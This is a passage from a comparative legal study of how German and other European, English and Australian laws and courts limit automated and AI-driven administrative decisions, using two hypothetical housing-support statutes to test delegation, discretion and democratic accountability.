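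The police bill lets the BKA include in an automated analysis data that it may access for its work, subject to purpose limitation, and bars direct connections to the internet and to non-police registers. But officers could run targeted queries of other state registers, even automated ones, and add the results. They could also direct an analysis at people who are not suspects, unless those people's interests prevail. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, fears that officers looking for specific information will end up searching a much larger body of data, and finds that the federal bills leave important questions about discrimination, human control and legal protection unanswered. The bills address discrimination and human control mostly by stating the desired result. A ban on discriminatory algorithms, for example, does not specify who tests the software,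 how often, or what difference in error rates would be too large.

Another criticism, the one most relevant to delegation, is Brüning's warning that the technology increasingly helps determine which patterns count as suspicious. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *A New Operating System of the State*, argue that such platforms shape what authorities can see and how they produce knowledge. Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, describes power shifting from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, adds that ministers cannot answer to parliament for software they do not understand.

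These arguments are strongest where a statute leaves the methods open. If neither parliament nor a published rule determines which statistical peculiarities deserve an officer's attention, the supplier's engineers or the training data will. Where the law ties each search to the facts of a case, as the criminal procedure bill does, the supplier has less influence over who becomes a suspect but still affects which connections an officer sees first.

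### The two housing statutes

The 2023 judgment concerned police who analyze people's data without their knowledge, so applying it to housing support is an inference. Housing applicants know they have applied, provide much of the data, receive a decision and can challenge it in court. The Court based its argument for compulsory publication on the secrecy of police analysis, so that argument is weaker for housing support.

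The threshold of an identifiable danger is also hard to apply to benefits law, because it exists to justify covert surveillance and an applicant for housing support is not a danger to anyone. Applied literally, it would require every benefits law to exclude self-learning systems, which reads too much into the ruling. A court would more likely ask whether the improvement in allocating support justifies the intrusion.

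The rest of the reasoning applies more easily to other agencies. A housing ministry is no freer than the police to use people's data for any purpose it chooses, and it can also learn private things about them by combining records. If the type of data and the methods matter when the state looks for criminals, it would be hard to argue that they don't matter when it decides who gets help with the rent.

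Version A, which tells the Minister to use an AI system to reduce hardship, limits neither the data nor the methods of analysis. A court would look at what this sentence permits. The ministry could try to combine applications with medical files, school records and social media posts, and a self-learning system could estimate how much each family is suffering. General data protection law would forbid some of this, but in 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court gave such general rules little weight because it was unclear how they applied to the analysis. A promise by the ministry to look only at incomes would not help much, just as the way Hesse's police actually used their law did not save it.

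Version A would therefore probably fail in Germany. It lacks the limits on data and methods that the 2023 judgment requires and the selection criteria that the rulings on university places require. The government's best defense would be that housing support affects fundamental rights less than police suspicion or access to a profession does, but that defense is weak when a family would otherwise have to sleep outside.

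Version B does much better. It adds a closed list of data to the ranked criteria in section 2, and the AI system may only apply these rules. An official with paper files could reach the same result, but much more slowly. Under the 2023 judgment, this is the mildest kind of analysis, for which purpose limitation may be enough.

A careful German parliament would still add a few sentences to Version B. The text rules out self-learning systems only by implication, because a program that found new criteria would not be applying section 2. Hamburg's failed wording suggests that an explicit ban is safer, for instance "The system may not derive criteria from data." The statute should also state when the ministry must delete the data and whether other authorities may use them. It could also require the ministry to publish its technical rules, including how it defines a home.

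Adding a precise goal to Version A, such as reducing the number of nights people spend without a home, would help less in Germany than in the United States. A model could still use any data to predict those nights and rank a family lower because of a medical diagnosis or the street where the parents grew up. A German court would probably want parliament to decide whether such facts may count.

The 2023 judgment would apply most directly if the ministry secretly assigned recipients fraud scores like the French ones. Neither version of the housing statute authorizes this. A parliament that wanted to allow it would have to set the basic limits on data and methods itself, much as it must for the police.

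## Fully automated decisions, discretion and democratic legitimation in Germany

A German parliament can specify the criteria and the data in a statute without specifying whether a person has to take part in each decision. For federal authorities, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) has set the general rule on this since January 1, 2017. The states have their own procedure acts, and in 2026 Bavaria's parliament chose a much more permissive rule.

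### The two conditions in section 35a

Section 35a covers administrative acts, which are binding decisions in individual cases, such as a building permit or a benefit notice. According to lexmea's text of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue such an act fully automatically only if a legal provision allows this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

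German statutes usually grant discretion (*Ermessen*) with the word "may". A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is the freedom to judge whether the conditions for a decision are met. Examiners have this freedom when they grade an oral exam, so a court will check whether they followed the rules but will not regrade the candidate.

A vague term in a statute does not by itself give an authority discretion or a margin of assessment. If a law requires an authority to exempt people who suffer "special hardship", the courts normally decide what hardship means, and each case has only one legally correct answer. Section 35a would then let a program decide, although recognizing hardship may take more judgment than many discretionary decisions do. The section excludes decisions from automation according to how fully courts can review them, which is only a rough guide to whether software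 can make them well.

A notice about Germany's broadcasting contribution meets both conditions. Every household owes the same monthly sum for public broadcasting, however many people or televisions it has. A household in arrears owes that sum multiplied by the number of months it is behind, before any late fee, and no official could lawfully arrive at another figure. Section 10a of the states' treaty on the contribution (*Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*) lets broadcasters issue such notices fully automatically where they have no discretion or margin of assessment.

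By contrast, a town has discretion when it allocates places at its Christmas market. Suppose 20 traders apply for 12 stalls. Germany's trade code lets the organizer turn some away for objective reasons such as lack of space, and the town might prefer variety, quality or a few newcomers, so many lists of 12 would be lawful. Under a rule like section 35a, the town could not leave the choice entirely to software, even if a bylaw allowed it.

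Version B of the housing statute resembles the broadcasting notice. Its section 5 permits an AI system, and its ranking leaves the Minister no choice among applicants. "Home" is vague, but a court can define it. Version A resembles the market, with far more at stake. It requires the Minister to use AI, and parliament can make an exception to one ordinary statute in another, so only the Constitution could invalidate Version A, not section 35a.

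### Different rules for taxes and social benefits

Parliament adopted two counterparts to section 35a in the same reform. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code lets tax offices assess taxes by computer alone unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code applies the same test to social benefits. Neither section requires a further legal provision or mentions discretion. Both rely instead on having an official handle unusual cases.

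Taxpayers can trigger this themselves by writing in the tax return's free-text field, which gives an official a reason to look at the case. In social benefits, the authority must consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and that the automated procedure would miss. German housing benefit belongs to the Social Code, so a real law like Version B would probably come under this rule. If a family wrote that it was sleeping on a relative's floor, the ministry could not ignore this just because the form had no box for it.

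An official will usually have reason to examine a case that calls for discretion, since discretion is meant to do justice to the individual case. But a program often selects which cases officials see, and an unusual case that it fails to recognize never reaches a person. Tax law addresses this problem by requiring that the risk-management software pick enough cases at random for full human review and that officials be able to pick others. The benefits rule contains no such requirement.

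### Whether an ordinance can give the permission

The "legal provision" (*Rechtsvorschrift*) that section 35a requires can be an act of parliament, an ordinance or a municipal bylaw. A minister with a suitable enabling statute could therefore permit automation by ordinance.

The essential-matters principle limits this option. For the broadcasting notice, it hardly matters who gives the permission, because the law already fixes every amount. It becomes more important that parliament itself gives the permission as the consequences for people's rights grow and as the software has more influence over the criteria.

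The Green group in Hesse's state parliament proposed a similar division in May 2025. Its bill, the *Gesetz zur Anwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung*, would let the state government set minimum standards for AI by ordinance but require a formal statute to extend AI to further discretionary decisions. The explanation attached to the bill cites the essential-matters principle. On this view, parliament may have to decide whether a human or a machine makes a decision, as well as the criteria for making it. The Constitutional Court's 2023 judgment on police software gives this view some support, since it required certain statutes to rule out self-learning systems explicitly.

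Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts decisions with legal effect that are based solely on automated processing. A member state may authorize such decisions by law, but that law must protect the people affected. The national constitution determines whether it must be an act of parliament. An ordinance that merely permits automated decisions is therefore risky, because it may lack both safeguards and parliament's approval.

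### Automated discretion by the end of 2026

Schleswig-Holstein already has a law on AI in its administration, the ITEG. *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung*, a set of slides by the lawyer David Wagner for NEGZ, a German network on digital government, outlines it. Authorities must classify each system as an assistant, a delegate or an autonomous decision-maker, and the controls increase with the level of automation. A person must take over if a case has special circumstances, or if the system works in a formally correct way but defeats the purpose of the law. At the two higher levels, a decision is void if the authority fails to disclose that it used AI, and the person affected can demand a free human review. These rules mainly cover how authorities supervise software and do less to settle which decisions it may make.

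The Hesse bill would keep the ban on automated discretion but add an exception for settled practice. German authorities must treat like cases alike, so a consistent practice can bind them. For example, a town may have discretion over café tables on the sidewalk but always approve them if two meters remain free for pedestrians. The town then no longer has a real choice in ordinary cases, so the bill would allow software to issue the permit.

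Ordinary cases are difficult to recognize. If a blind neighbor uses the same sidewalk every day, the town may have good reason to depart from its practice, but a program that measures only the sidewalk's width would not account for this. Under the bill's remedy, modeled on Schleswig-Holstein's, the person who received the decision could demand a review within a month, and only a human could then issue a new decision. The neighbor could not use this remedy because the café owner received the permit.

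The bill was still a proposal when a committee of the Hessischer Landtag (2025) held a hearing on November 6, 2025. One speaker complained of great legal uncertainty about where authorities may use AI, and argued that the EU's AI Act does not regulate the use of AI at all. The claim about the Act goes too far, since it bans some uses and imposes duties on those who deploy high-risk systems. However, the Act sets no general rule for when an official must exercise discretion personally.

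Bavaria went much further with a bill of July 15, 2026. Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026) allows fully automatic administrative acts, and it allows AI in administrative procedures unless other rules forbid it. As introduced, the bill does not exclude discretionary decisions or require a separate permission for each field. The state parliament has since passed the law with the votes of the governing parties, and the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that AI will in principle be able to make discretionary decisions in all administrative matters. Florian Herrmann, the minister who heads the state chancellery, named subsidies, public procurement, market admissions and simple building permits as the most sensible first uses.

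The main safeguards are in an existing law, Bavaria's Digital Act. Authorities must regularly check fully automated systems for suitability, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and must provide suitable controls and legal protection when they use AI. They need specific statutory authority to enforce a fully automated decision immediately. Opponents wanted more safeguards. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the new law a "blank check for AI", and Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits. Herrmann replied that humans also make mistakes and that courts overturn their decisions too.

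VBV (2026), the association of Bavaria's administrative judges, had raised a more specific objection before the bill reached parliament. Courts check whether an authority stayed within the legal limits and used its discretion for the purpose of the law, but they do not replace that discretion with their own. They therefore need to know the authority's reasons. The judges asked which considerations they should review if nobody knows how the AI reached its result. They also doubted that a system based on probabilities can weigh an individual case properly. Herrmann's reply does not answer the objection about reasons, because a court can overturn a bad human decision only if it can find out what was wrong with it.

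The law also raises a problem under the essential-matters principle. Parliament itself gave the permission, but in one general clause that covers almost everything Bavarian authorities do. In 1972 the Constitutional Court rejected Hamburg's University Act because it authorized the selection of students without naming the criteria. Bavaria can answer that each specialized law already limits the discretion it grants, and that the new clause only lets a machine exercise that discretion instead of an official. This answer is adequate for decisions about market stalls but much weaker for an order to demolish someone's home. The official explanation states that constitutional limits still apply, so courts can confine the clause to less serious decisions without striking it down.

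Federal law has changed less. In July 2026 the judges' association cited section 35a as still excluding discretionary decisions from full automation. The Bundesregierung (2026) reported in June that the interior ministry was coordinating a proposal on deemed approvals, under which an applicant receives a permit if the authority misses a deadline. *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* (2026) on FinanzNachrichten.de reported that by November the ministry had a draft amending the Administrative Procedure Act, including deemed approvals for businesses. Deemed approvals also reduce the role of human judgment, but a missed deadline rather than a program determines the result.

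The federal government is proposing a specialized law for migration. Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) would amend the Asylum Act, among other laws. On July 29, the cabinet backed the use of AI on asylum applications, as the Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026) reports. A specialized law lets parliament debate the risks of one field, which fits the essential-matters principle better than a general clause does. However, a law that permits the use of AI on asylum applications does not necessarily allow AI to decide them.

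| Rule | Further legal permission needed? | May software exercise discretion? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 35a, federal | Yes | No | In force since 2017 |
| Tax assessments | No | Not mentioned; unusual cases go to an official | In force since 2017 |
| Social benefits | No | Not mentioned; unusual cases go to an official | In force since 2017 |
| Hesse bill | No | Only where settled practice dictates the result | Proposed in May 2025 |
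| Bavarian law | No | Yes, unless other law forbids it | Passed in 2026 |

### The chain of legitimation

Even if parliament permits automated discretion, the Basic Law requires a chain of legitimation from the voters to whoever makes the decision. The Constitutional Court looks for two main kinds of connection.

- **Personal legitimation** comes from the unbroken series of appointments between the elected parliament and the caseworker.
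- **Substantive legitimation** comes from control over content, through the statutes and instructions that the caseworker has to follow and the minister's duty to answer for the result.

The Federal Constitutional Court judges whether personal and substantive legitimation are sufficient together, so strength in one can partly make up for weakness in the other. In 1995 it reviewed a Schleswig-Holstein law that gave public employees' representatives a say in nearly all internal matters and let conciliation boards settle many disputes. The Court held that someone accountable to parliament must make the final decision on matters that significantly affect public duties, so an independent board could not make it, even if the board's procedure was fair.

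In 2002, the Court was more flexible about two public water associations in the Ruhr region, whose governing bodies included people outside the usual chain of appointments. It accepted this arrangement because a statute sufficiently defined the associations' tasks and powers, and accountable officials supervised them. The ruling concerned self-governing bodies, which have more freedom than a ministry.

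### Whether software breaks the chain

An AI system has no personal legitimation, because nobody appoints it to an office. The objection is that if such a system chooses among lawful outcomes, something outside the chain of democratic legitimation exercises state power.

One reply is that the system needs no democratic legitimation of its own, because that of the authority deploying it is sufficient. In German law, a traffic light issues binding orders to drivers, but nobody thinks it must be appointed as an official would be. Officials decided where to put it and how it should work, and the authority is responsible for its signals. The same reasoning covers a program that calculates what someone owes in broadcasting fees.

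Another reply is that software follows instructions more closely than people do. When a minister changes a housing rule, some caseworkers may miss the new guidance or apply it differently, whereas a rule-based program applies the new rule everywhere as soon as it is updated. Automation might therefore strengthen substantive legitimation while weakening personal legitimation.

Both replies work well for fixed rules and less well for learning systems. According to the explanation of the Hesse bill, nobody can reliably bind a self-learning AI's use of discretion, because the system keeps developing, and discretion is an act of human will. The second argument assumes its conclusion, since the dispute is about whether a machine may take over that act. The first is stronger because it concerns control. A minister can instruct a language model in plain words, but if the instruction leaves the important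 choice open, it remains unclear who made that choice, even when the model follows the instruction exactly.

Under Version B, both kinds of legitimation are strong because the statute settles the ranking and an official can decide a case afresh. Both are weak under Version A, because no appointed person has to choose whose hardship matters most and parliament has not chosen either. The ministry could strengthen the chain of legitimation by writing binding criteria and letting an official make the final decision, but this would not satisfy the essential-matters principle.

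Schleswig-Holstein's law tries to keep a person involved in decisions made with AI. Each authority must name a contact for its use of AI, who ensures that every decision can be traced to an employee, and someone must be able to change the result. The traceability is useful only if that employee has the time and information to notice mistakes.

### Whether a minister can answer for the system

The last link in the chain of democratic legitimation is the minister's responsibility to parliament. *Parlamentarische Informationsrechte und Gewaltenteilung in der neueren Rechtsprechung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (von Achenbach 2017) explains that parliament can hold the government to account only as far as it knows what the executive is doing, and that its right to ask questions is its most important means of finding out.

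Nicklas applies this to Palantir's police software. The debate has concentrated on fundamental rights and data protection, but Nicklas argues that the constitutional rules on how the branches of government relate to each other impose a separate limit. The executive must itself understand how the software works, because otherwise it cannot account for its use to parliament and the public cannot meaningfully debate it. Better data protection would not solve this problem, because the software could handle every file lawfully while the ministry did not know why it marked one person as important and ignored another.

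Nicklas's argument is defensible if "the executive" means the ministry as a whole and not the minister personally. Otherwise it is open to the objection that ministers answer for many things they do not understand, such as vaccines and bridges, by relying on tests, documentation and experts in the ministry. For a housing system, someone on the staff should be able to tell parliament which facts affect the ranking, how often the system makes mistakes and who can change it. A ministry that has to ask the supplier for each answer and cannot check the reply does not meet that standard.

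In a 2017 case about the state-owned railway, Deutsche Bahn, the Constitutional Court held that contractual promises of confidentiality do not by themselves limit parliament's right to information, so a contract with an AI supplier is not a sufficient reason to withhold information. The government may still have to protect genuine trade secrets, but it has to justify doing so. The ruling helps parliament when the government has the information or can get it, but much less when even the supplier cannot explain why a model produced a particular result.

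### Software that only prepares decisions

Section 35a applies only to fully automated acts. An authority can avoid it by having software draft the decision and an official approve it, and many uses of AI in German offices take this form.

The Hesse bill would regulate such uses too. Officials would have to check every AI-prepared result for plausibility. If a high-risk system or one that profiles people had prepared the decision, the authority would have to explain why it followed or rejected the recommendation. This would not apply in an emergency or if the system had no significant influence, for instance because it only sorted documents. Software that proposes the amount of a benefit would not fall under this last exception.

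The GDPR may also treat a recommendation as a decision. NEGZ points to the test in the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on credit scores, which is whether an automated assessment decisively guides what happens next. By that test, archiving and sorting are fairly safe, but drafting a complete notice or weighing all the discretionary factors is risky. Wagner also warns that authorities will struggle to prove they have countered automation bias. More frequent overrides would not be good proof, because officials can override software for bad reasons, as the American bail study found.

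The essential-matters principle applies whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. The police software in the 2023 judgment only prepared decisions, but the Constitutional Court still required parliament to limit the software's data and methods. If a model drew up a list under Version A and a caseworker approved every name on it, the ministry could argue that section 35a did not apply, but the statute would still lack the criteria that the principle requires.

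An approval can preserve the chain of legitimation if the official is free to reject the proposal and knows enough to do so, which depends as much on working conditions as on legal powers. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* that police software quickly becomes indispensable and can remove bureaucratic friction that serves as a check on state power. An official who has to request a file from another office must explain why it is needed, and a colleague there may refuse. If a platform delivers the file in a second, that colleague has no chance to refuse. A final signature does not replace this check, because the software has already determined what the official sees.

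## How courts and legislatures elsewhere have limited automated decisions

Courts and legislatures outside Germany and the United States have mostly limited automated decisions in three ways. They forbid software from setting its own criteria, they require a statute or other published rules before an authority may use it, or they require a human decision. Few go as far as the German essential-matters principle.

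| Place | Software | Legal basis | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | Any algorithm that decides individual cases for an authority | Constitution, data protection law | Ban on self-set criteria |
| EU, 2022 | Screening of air passengers | Directive on passenger data, EU Charter | Ban on self-set criteria; human review |
| Finland, 2023 | Automated administrative decisions | Constitution, Administrative Procedure Act | Statute required; ban on self-set criteria |
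| England, 2020 | Police facial recognition | Right to private life | Published rules required |
| Austria, 2026 bill | Automated administrative decisions | Administrative Procedure Act | Statute and ordinance required; human decision if someone objects |
| Australia, 2018 | Computer-generated tax letter | Legal meaning of "decision" | Human decision required |
| Italy, 2019 | Placement of teachers | Administrative law, GDPR | Human control required |
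| EU, 2023 | Credit scores | GDPR | Human decision required, with exceptions |

### Software that sets its own criteria

In 2018 the French parliament extended the cases in which an authority may decide about a person by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which can review statutes before they take effect, with an argument close to a delegation claim. The French Constitution gives the power to issue regulations mainly to the Prime Minister, and the senators said that an authority using self-learning software would give up this power to algorithms that define their own rules. They also argued that no one could publish those rules in advance.

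The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld the law. The Council reasoned that the law only lets an authority apply rules and criteria that the "controller", the body responsible for the data processing, has defined in advance, so nobody gives up any power. But the Council held that an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies may not be the sole basis of an individual decision unless the controller checks and validates the changes.

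The Council also relied on several safeguards in the law:

- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main features. If the authority has to keep these secret, it may not decide by that algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which must then reconsider without relying exclusively on the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

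The exception for validated changes could allow a ministry to retrain its model every month and approve each new version after checking its overall error rate. However, the controller must also be able to explain to each person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm handled their case. A ministry that did not understand its model could not do that, so the duty to explain probably restricts self-learning systems more than the duty to validate changes does.

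The limit also covers only decisions based solely on an algorithm. The French fraud score seems to fall outside it, because investigators looked into each case before anyone lost a benefit.

The French rule requires humans to control the criteria, but it allows the administration to set them. A ministry that wrote its own definition of hardship under Version A of the housing statute would satisfy this part of the decision, but not the German courts. A separate French rule, based on Article 34 of the Constitution, governs what parliament must settle. The Council applied that rule in the same decision when it struck down a phrase that let bodies "under the control of public authority" process data about criminal convictions, because parliament had not specified which bodies or for what purposes. It did not apply the rule to the choice of an algorithm's criteria.

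The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reached a similar result for air travel. An EU directive requires national units to screen passenger records for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The units may compare the records with certain databases or with "pre-determined criteria". A Belgian human-rights group challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

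Changing the weights of criteria can change who is flagged, even if nobody adds a criterion. Suppose a unit flags every passenger with at least five points, and gives three points for paying in cash and one for a one-way ticket. A passenger who does both has four points and is not flagged. If the software then learns from recent matches to give four points for cash, it will flag the same passenger. German case law leaves some doubt about whether a model may learn the weights of criteria that parliament has listed. The CJEU did not allow it here, at least without human review.

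The CJEU also reasoned that officials, who must individually review every match, can hardly do so if they cannot find out why the program produced it, and that passengers would have trouble proving discrimination in court. Both reasons apply equally to an opaque model that has stopped learning, although the wording about systems that modify themselves does not clearly cover such a model. A government could argue that the model's criteria are pre-determined because they are fixed before use, but that argument works only if somebody can say what the criteria are.

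The Court also set requirements for criteria written by humans. They must target people whom officials could reasonably suspect, and must take account of facts both for and against a passenger. A criterion that puts members of one ethnic group, for example, at a particular disadvantage is prohibited even if its wording is neutral. The officials who review the computer's results need clear rules for doing so, and their conclusion takes precedence over the computer's.

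The units write these criteria together with other authorities, and no parliament has to approve them. The German judgment of 2023 on police software was stricter on this point.

### A statute or published rules

Finland barred automated systems from setting their own criteria and also demanded legislation. It has no constitutional court, so a parliamentary committee examines whether bills are constitutional. In 2018 and 2019 this committee considered proposals that would have let the immigration service make automated decisions. It pressed for a general law instead of separate permissions for each agency. One concern was that the Finnish Constitution makes officials personally answerable for the lawfulness of their actions, and it was unclear who would answer for a decision that no official had made.

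The general law took effect on May 1, 2023, mainly as an amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may automate a case if nothing in it calls for individual consideration, or if a person has already assessed the parts that do. People must write the processing rules beforehand, based on the applicable law, so the rules cannot include criteria that a model has derived from data. Anyone who does not get what they asked for must be able to request a correction free of charge, and software alone may not decide that request.

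The Finnish rule is more practical than Germany's section 35a, which depends on whether the statute grants discretion. Under Version B, for instance, a Finnish official could decide whether a relative's floor counts as a home and let a program do the ranking. Version A could not be automated at all until people had written rules for hardship. The Finnish rule does not require parliament to write those rules, although the Finnish Constitution separately requires an act of parliament for the basic rules on individuals' rights and duties.

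Galetta and Hofmann (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz kommt, das öffentliche Recht bleibt*, cite research on neighboring Norway, where software of the Finnish type already decides most applications for housing allowance and more than 70 percent of those to the state student-loan fund. They add that authorities elsewhere in Europe that are considering full automation currently use rule-based systems to produce the final document.

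In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), England's Court of Appeal required clearer rules for police facial recognition, but not a statute. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, objected to cameras that had scanned faces in a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest. The software compared each face with a watchlist, and the police deleted the data at once if there was no match. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, any interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", so rules must limit what officials can do.

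The court found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom they could put on a watchlist and where they could place the cameras. One permitted category covered people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could be almost anyone. This resembles the German objection to open-ended police laws, but the remedy was much milder. Because "law" in Article 8 includes published policies, the police could fill the gaps themselves, without an act of Parliament.

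*Bridges* is therefore closer to the Arkansas home-care case, in which the state only had to adopt its algorithm as a proper rule. The Court of Appeal also held that the police had breached their equality duty, because they had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework specific to facial recognition, so Parliament may eventually decide what the court left to police policy.

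Britain, by contrast, has loosened its limits on ordinary automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on fully automated decisions with a broader permission. People must still be able to contest a significant decision and get a human to intervene, and stricter conditions apply to sensitive data.

Austria is trying to authorize automation in almost every field at once. Under current law, a human must approve each decision of an authority, according to the explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*) to the government's bill, so full automation needs a statutory basis. The bill (*Regierungsvorlage*), dated June 17, 2026, would provide one in a new section 18a of the Administrative Procedure Act. The highest authority responsible for a subject, rather than Parliament, could name the matters open to automation by ordinance. If it did not, the authority handling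 the cases could issue such an ordinance itself.

The bill limits that choice. A matter must be suitable for automation, given its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology. The authority must keep a "determining influence" over the process, which requires at least a sufficiently traceable system, a documented test before use, the ability to intervene and continuing checks. It must also announce on its website which matters it automates.

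The strongest safeguard is the right to void an automated decision by objecting within two weeks. The person objecting does not have to prove a mistake, and the authority may not automate the new decision. In one further case, the authority may cancel or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months. It must protect acquired rights as far as possible, but a family that signed a lease after being granted support could still lose that support.

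Critics focus on what the bill leaves to the administration. In *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*, a comment written for the digital-rights group epicenter.works, Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) object that the April draft moves a central decision from parliament to ordinances without adequate guidelines. They also want parliament itself to exclude sensitive fields such as asylum. The June bill kept the same basic division between parliament and the administration.

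The objection is constitutionally sound, because the Austrian Constitution requires statutes to guide administrative action and ordinances to stay within those statutes. The government can reply, as Bavaria can, that each specialized statute still sets the limits. That reply is convincing if the specialized statute is precise, but weak if the statute resembles Version A.

Kneidinger and Lohninger also criticize the draft for treating rule-based programs and learning systems alike, which bears directly on who sets the criteria. The bill still treats them alike. It requires traceability but, unlike Finnish law, does not say that people must write the rules. In its open letter *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, epicenter.works accepts full automation for clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures but argues that language models work in a fundamentally different way. A court could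 perhaps read a ban on opaque models into "determining influence", but parliament could make the ban explicit in one sentence.

Klagsverband (2026), an association that supports people in discrimination cases, also complained that the draft did not make clear whether authorities could use systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk. ÖRAK, the Austrian bar, wanted a human to bear final responsibility, since the draft attributed decisions only to "the authority". The Finnish committee had a similar concern about accountability, but Austria's bill contains no comparable solution.

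Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI-based automation* that EU principles call for more than a law that merely permits automation. They think the legal basis should define a system's capabilities in some detail beforehand, and that each decision should include detailed reasons, especially about the data it used. Without such reasons, a human reviewer has little to review. Austria's bill specifies testing and correction in some detail, but contains much less detail about what a system may do.

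### A human decision

The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how a requirement of human thought can hurt the person it might seem to protect. An officer entered information into a computer template, which produced a letter offering to settle a taxpayer's debt of tax and interest for a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars. The taxpayer paid. The tax office then said that the letter was a mistake, that nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest, and that he still owed it.

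The Full Federal Court agreed by two votes to one. It held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The officer had not considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision that could bind the tax office. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change as agencies automate their work, and that people must be able to rely on official letters.

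The majority's rule does not stop an agency from using a machine to decide cases, but it makes the legal status of the result doubtful. If a program rejected a family's application for housing, the agency could argue that there was no decision for a court to review. Some Australian statutes avoid this by treating a computer's result as the decision of the responsible official. The family then has a decision to challenge, but the law attributes to the official a decision that nobody considered. After the Robodebt scandal over unlawful automated welfare debts, the government began consulting in November 2024 on a general framework for automated decisions.

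Italy's Council of State, the highest administrative court, changed its position on automated decisions within a year. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to place thousands of teachers. Kneidinger and Lohninger recount that problems in its design led it to send some of them to unsuitable or unreasonable locations. In April 2019 (judgment 2270), the Council of State accepted algorithms for standardized procedures that involve no discretion. It treated the algorithm's rule as an administrative rule, which had to be public, reasonable and open to full review by a judge. Officials had to exercise any discretion when they designed the program.

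In December 2019 (judgment 8472), the court saw no reason to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion, but it set three conditions for their use. People must be able to learn that an algorithm is in use and understand how it works, a human must be able to check, confirm or reject its result, and it must not discriminate. The ministry lost because nobody could work out how its program had assigned the posts.

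The later position describes programming more accurately. Galetta and Hofmann (2024) call it an illusion that public law can remove discretion and produce automated decisions with indisputable results. In most cases, they argue, programmers write interpretations and discretionary choices into the software. The French housing-benefit code is an example. A rule that allows automation only for decisions without discretion can therefore hide these choices, whereas a duty to disclose the algorithm exposes them. But disclosure does not determine who should have made them, and the Council of State left that to the ministry.

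Italian legislators have since moved closer to requiring a human decision. A 2023 code on public procurement adopted the court's three conditions. Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general law on AI, goes further by allowing public authorities to use AI only in a supporting role. A person keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible for the outcome.

Any such rule depends on whether the human really decides. The CJEU addressed this in *Case C-634/21* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and it said that the banks made the actual decisions.

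The CJEU held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, itself makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it calculates a person's credit score, if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision, and the bank would not know how the score was calculated. Such a calculation is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorizes it and provides safeguards. Public authorities will usually have to rely on the last ground, so for them Article 22's limit on decisions made without human involvement usually becomes a requirement that a law authorize those decisions.

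Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the holding rests on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. How often people follow the software can therefore decide the legal question. In *Consumers' Research*, by contrast, Justice Kagan thought it irrelevant how freely the FCC approved its contractor's figures. The European test is also harder to evade than the one in *State v. Loomis*, because a bank cannot avoid it merely by saying that it considered other evidence.

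This test has its own weakness, because a high rate of agreement is as ambiguous here as it was in the Polish job centers. It is also unclear how the test applies when one authority both calculates a score and acts on it, since the Court was concerned about a gap between two organizations. Even so, a ministry that used a model to rank families under Version A and approved nearly every result could hardly rely on its officials' signatures alone.

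The test may also miss serious harm from software that has less influence. *When is a decision automated* cites the Dutch childcare-benefits affair as an example of a system that harmed thousands of families without making the final decision.

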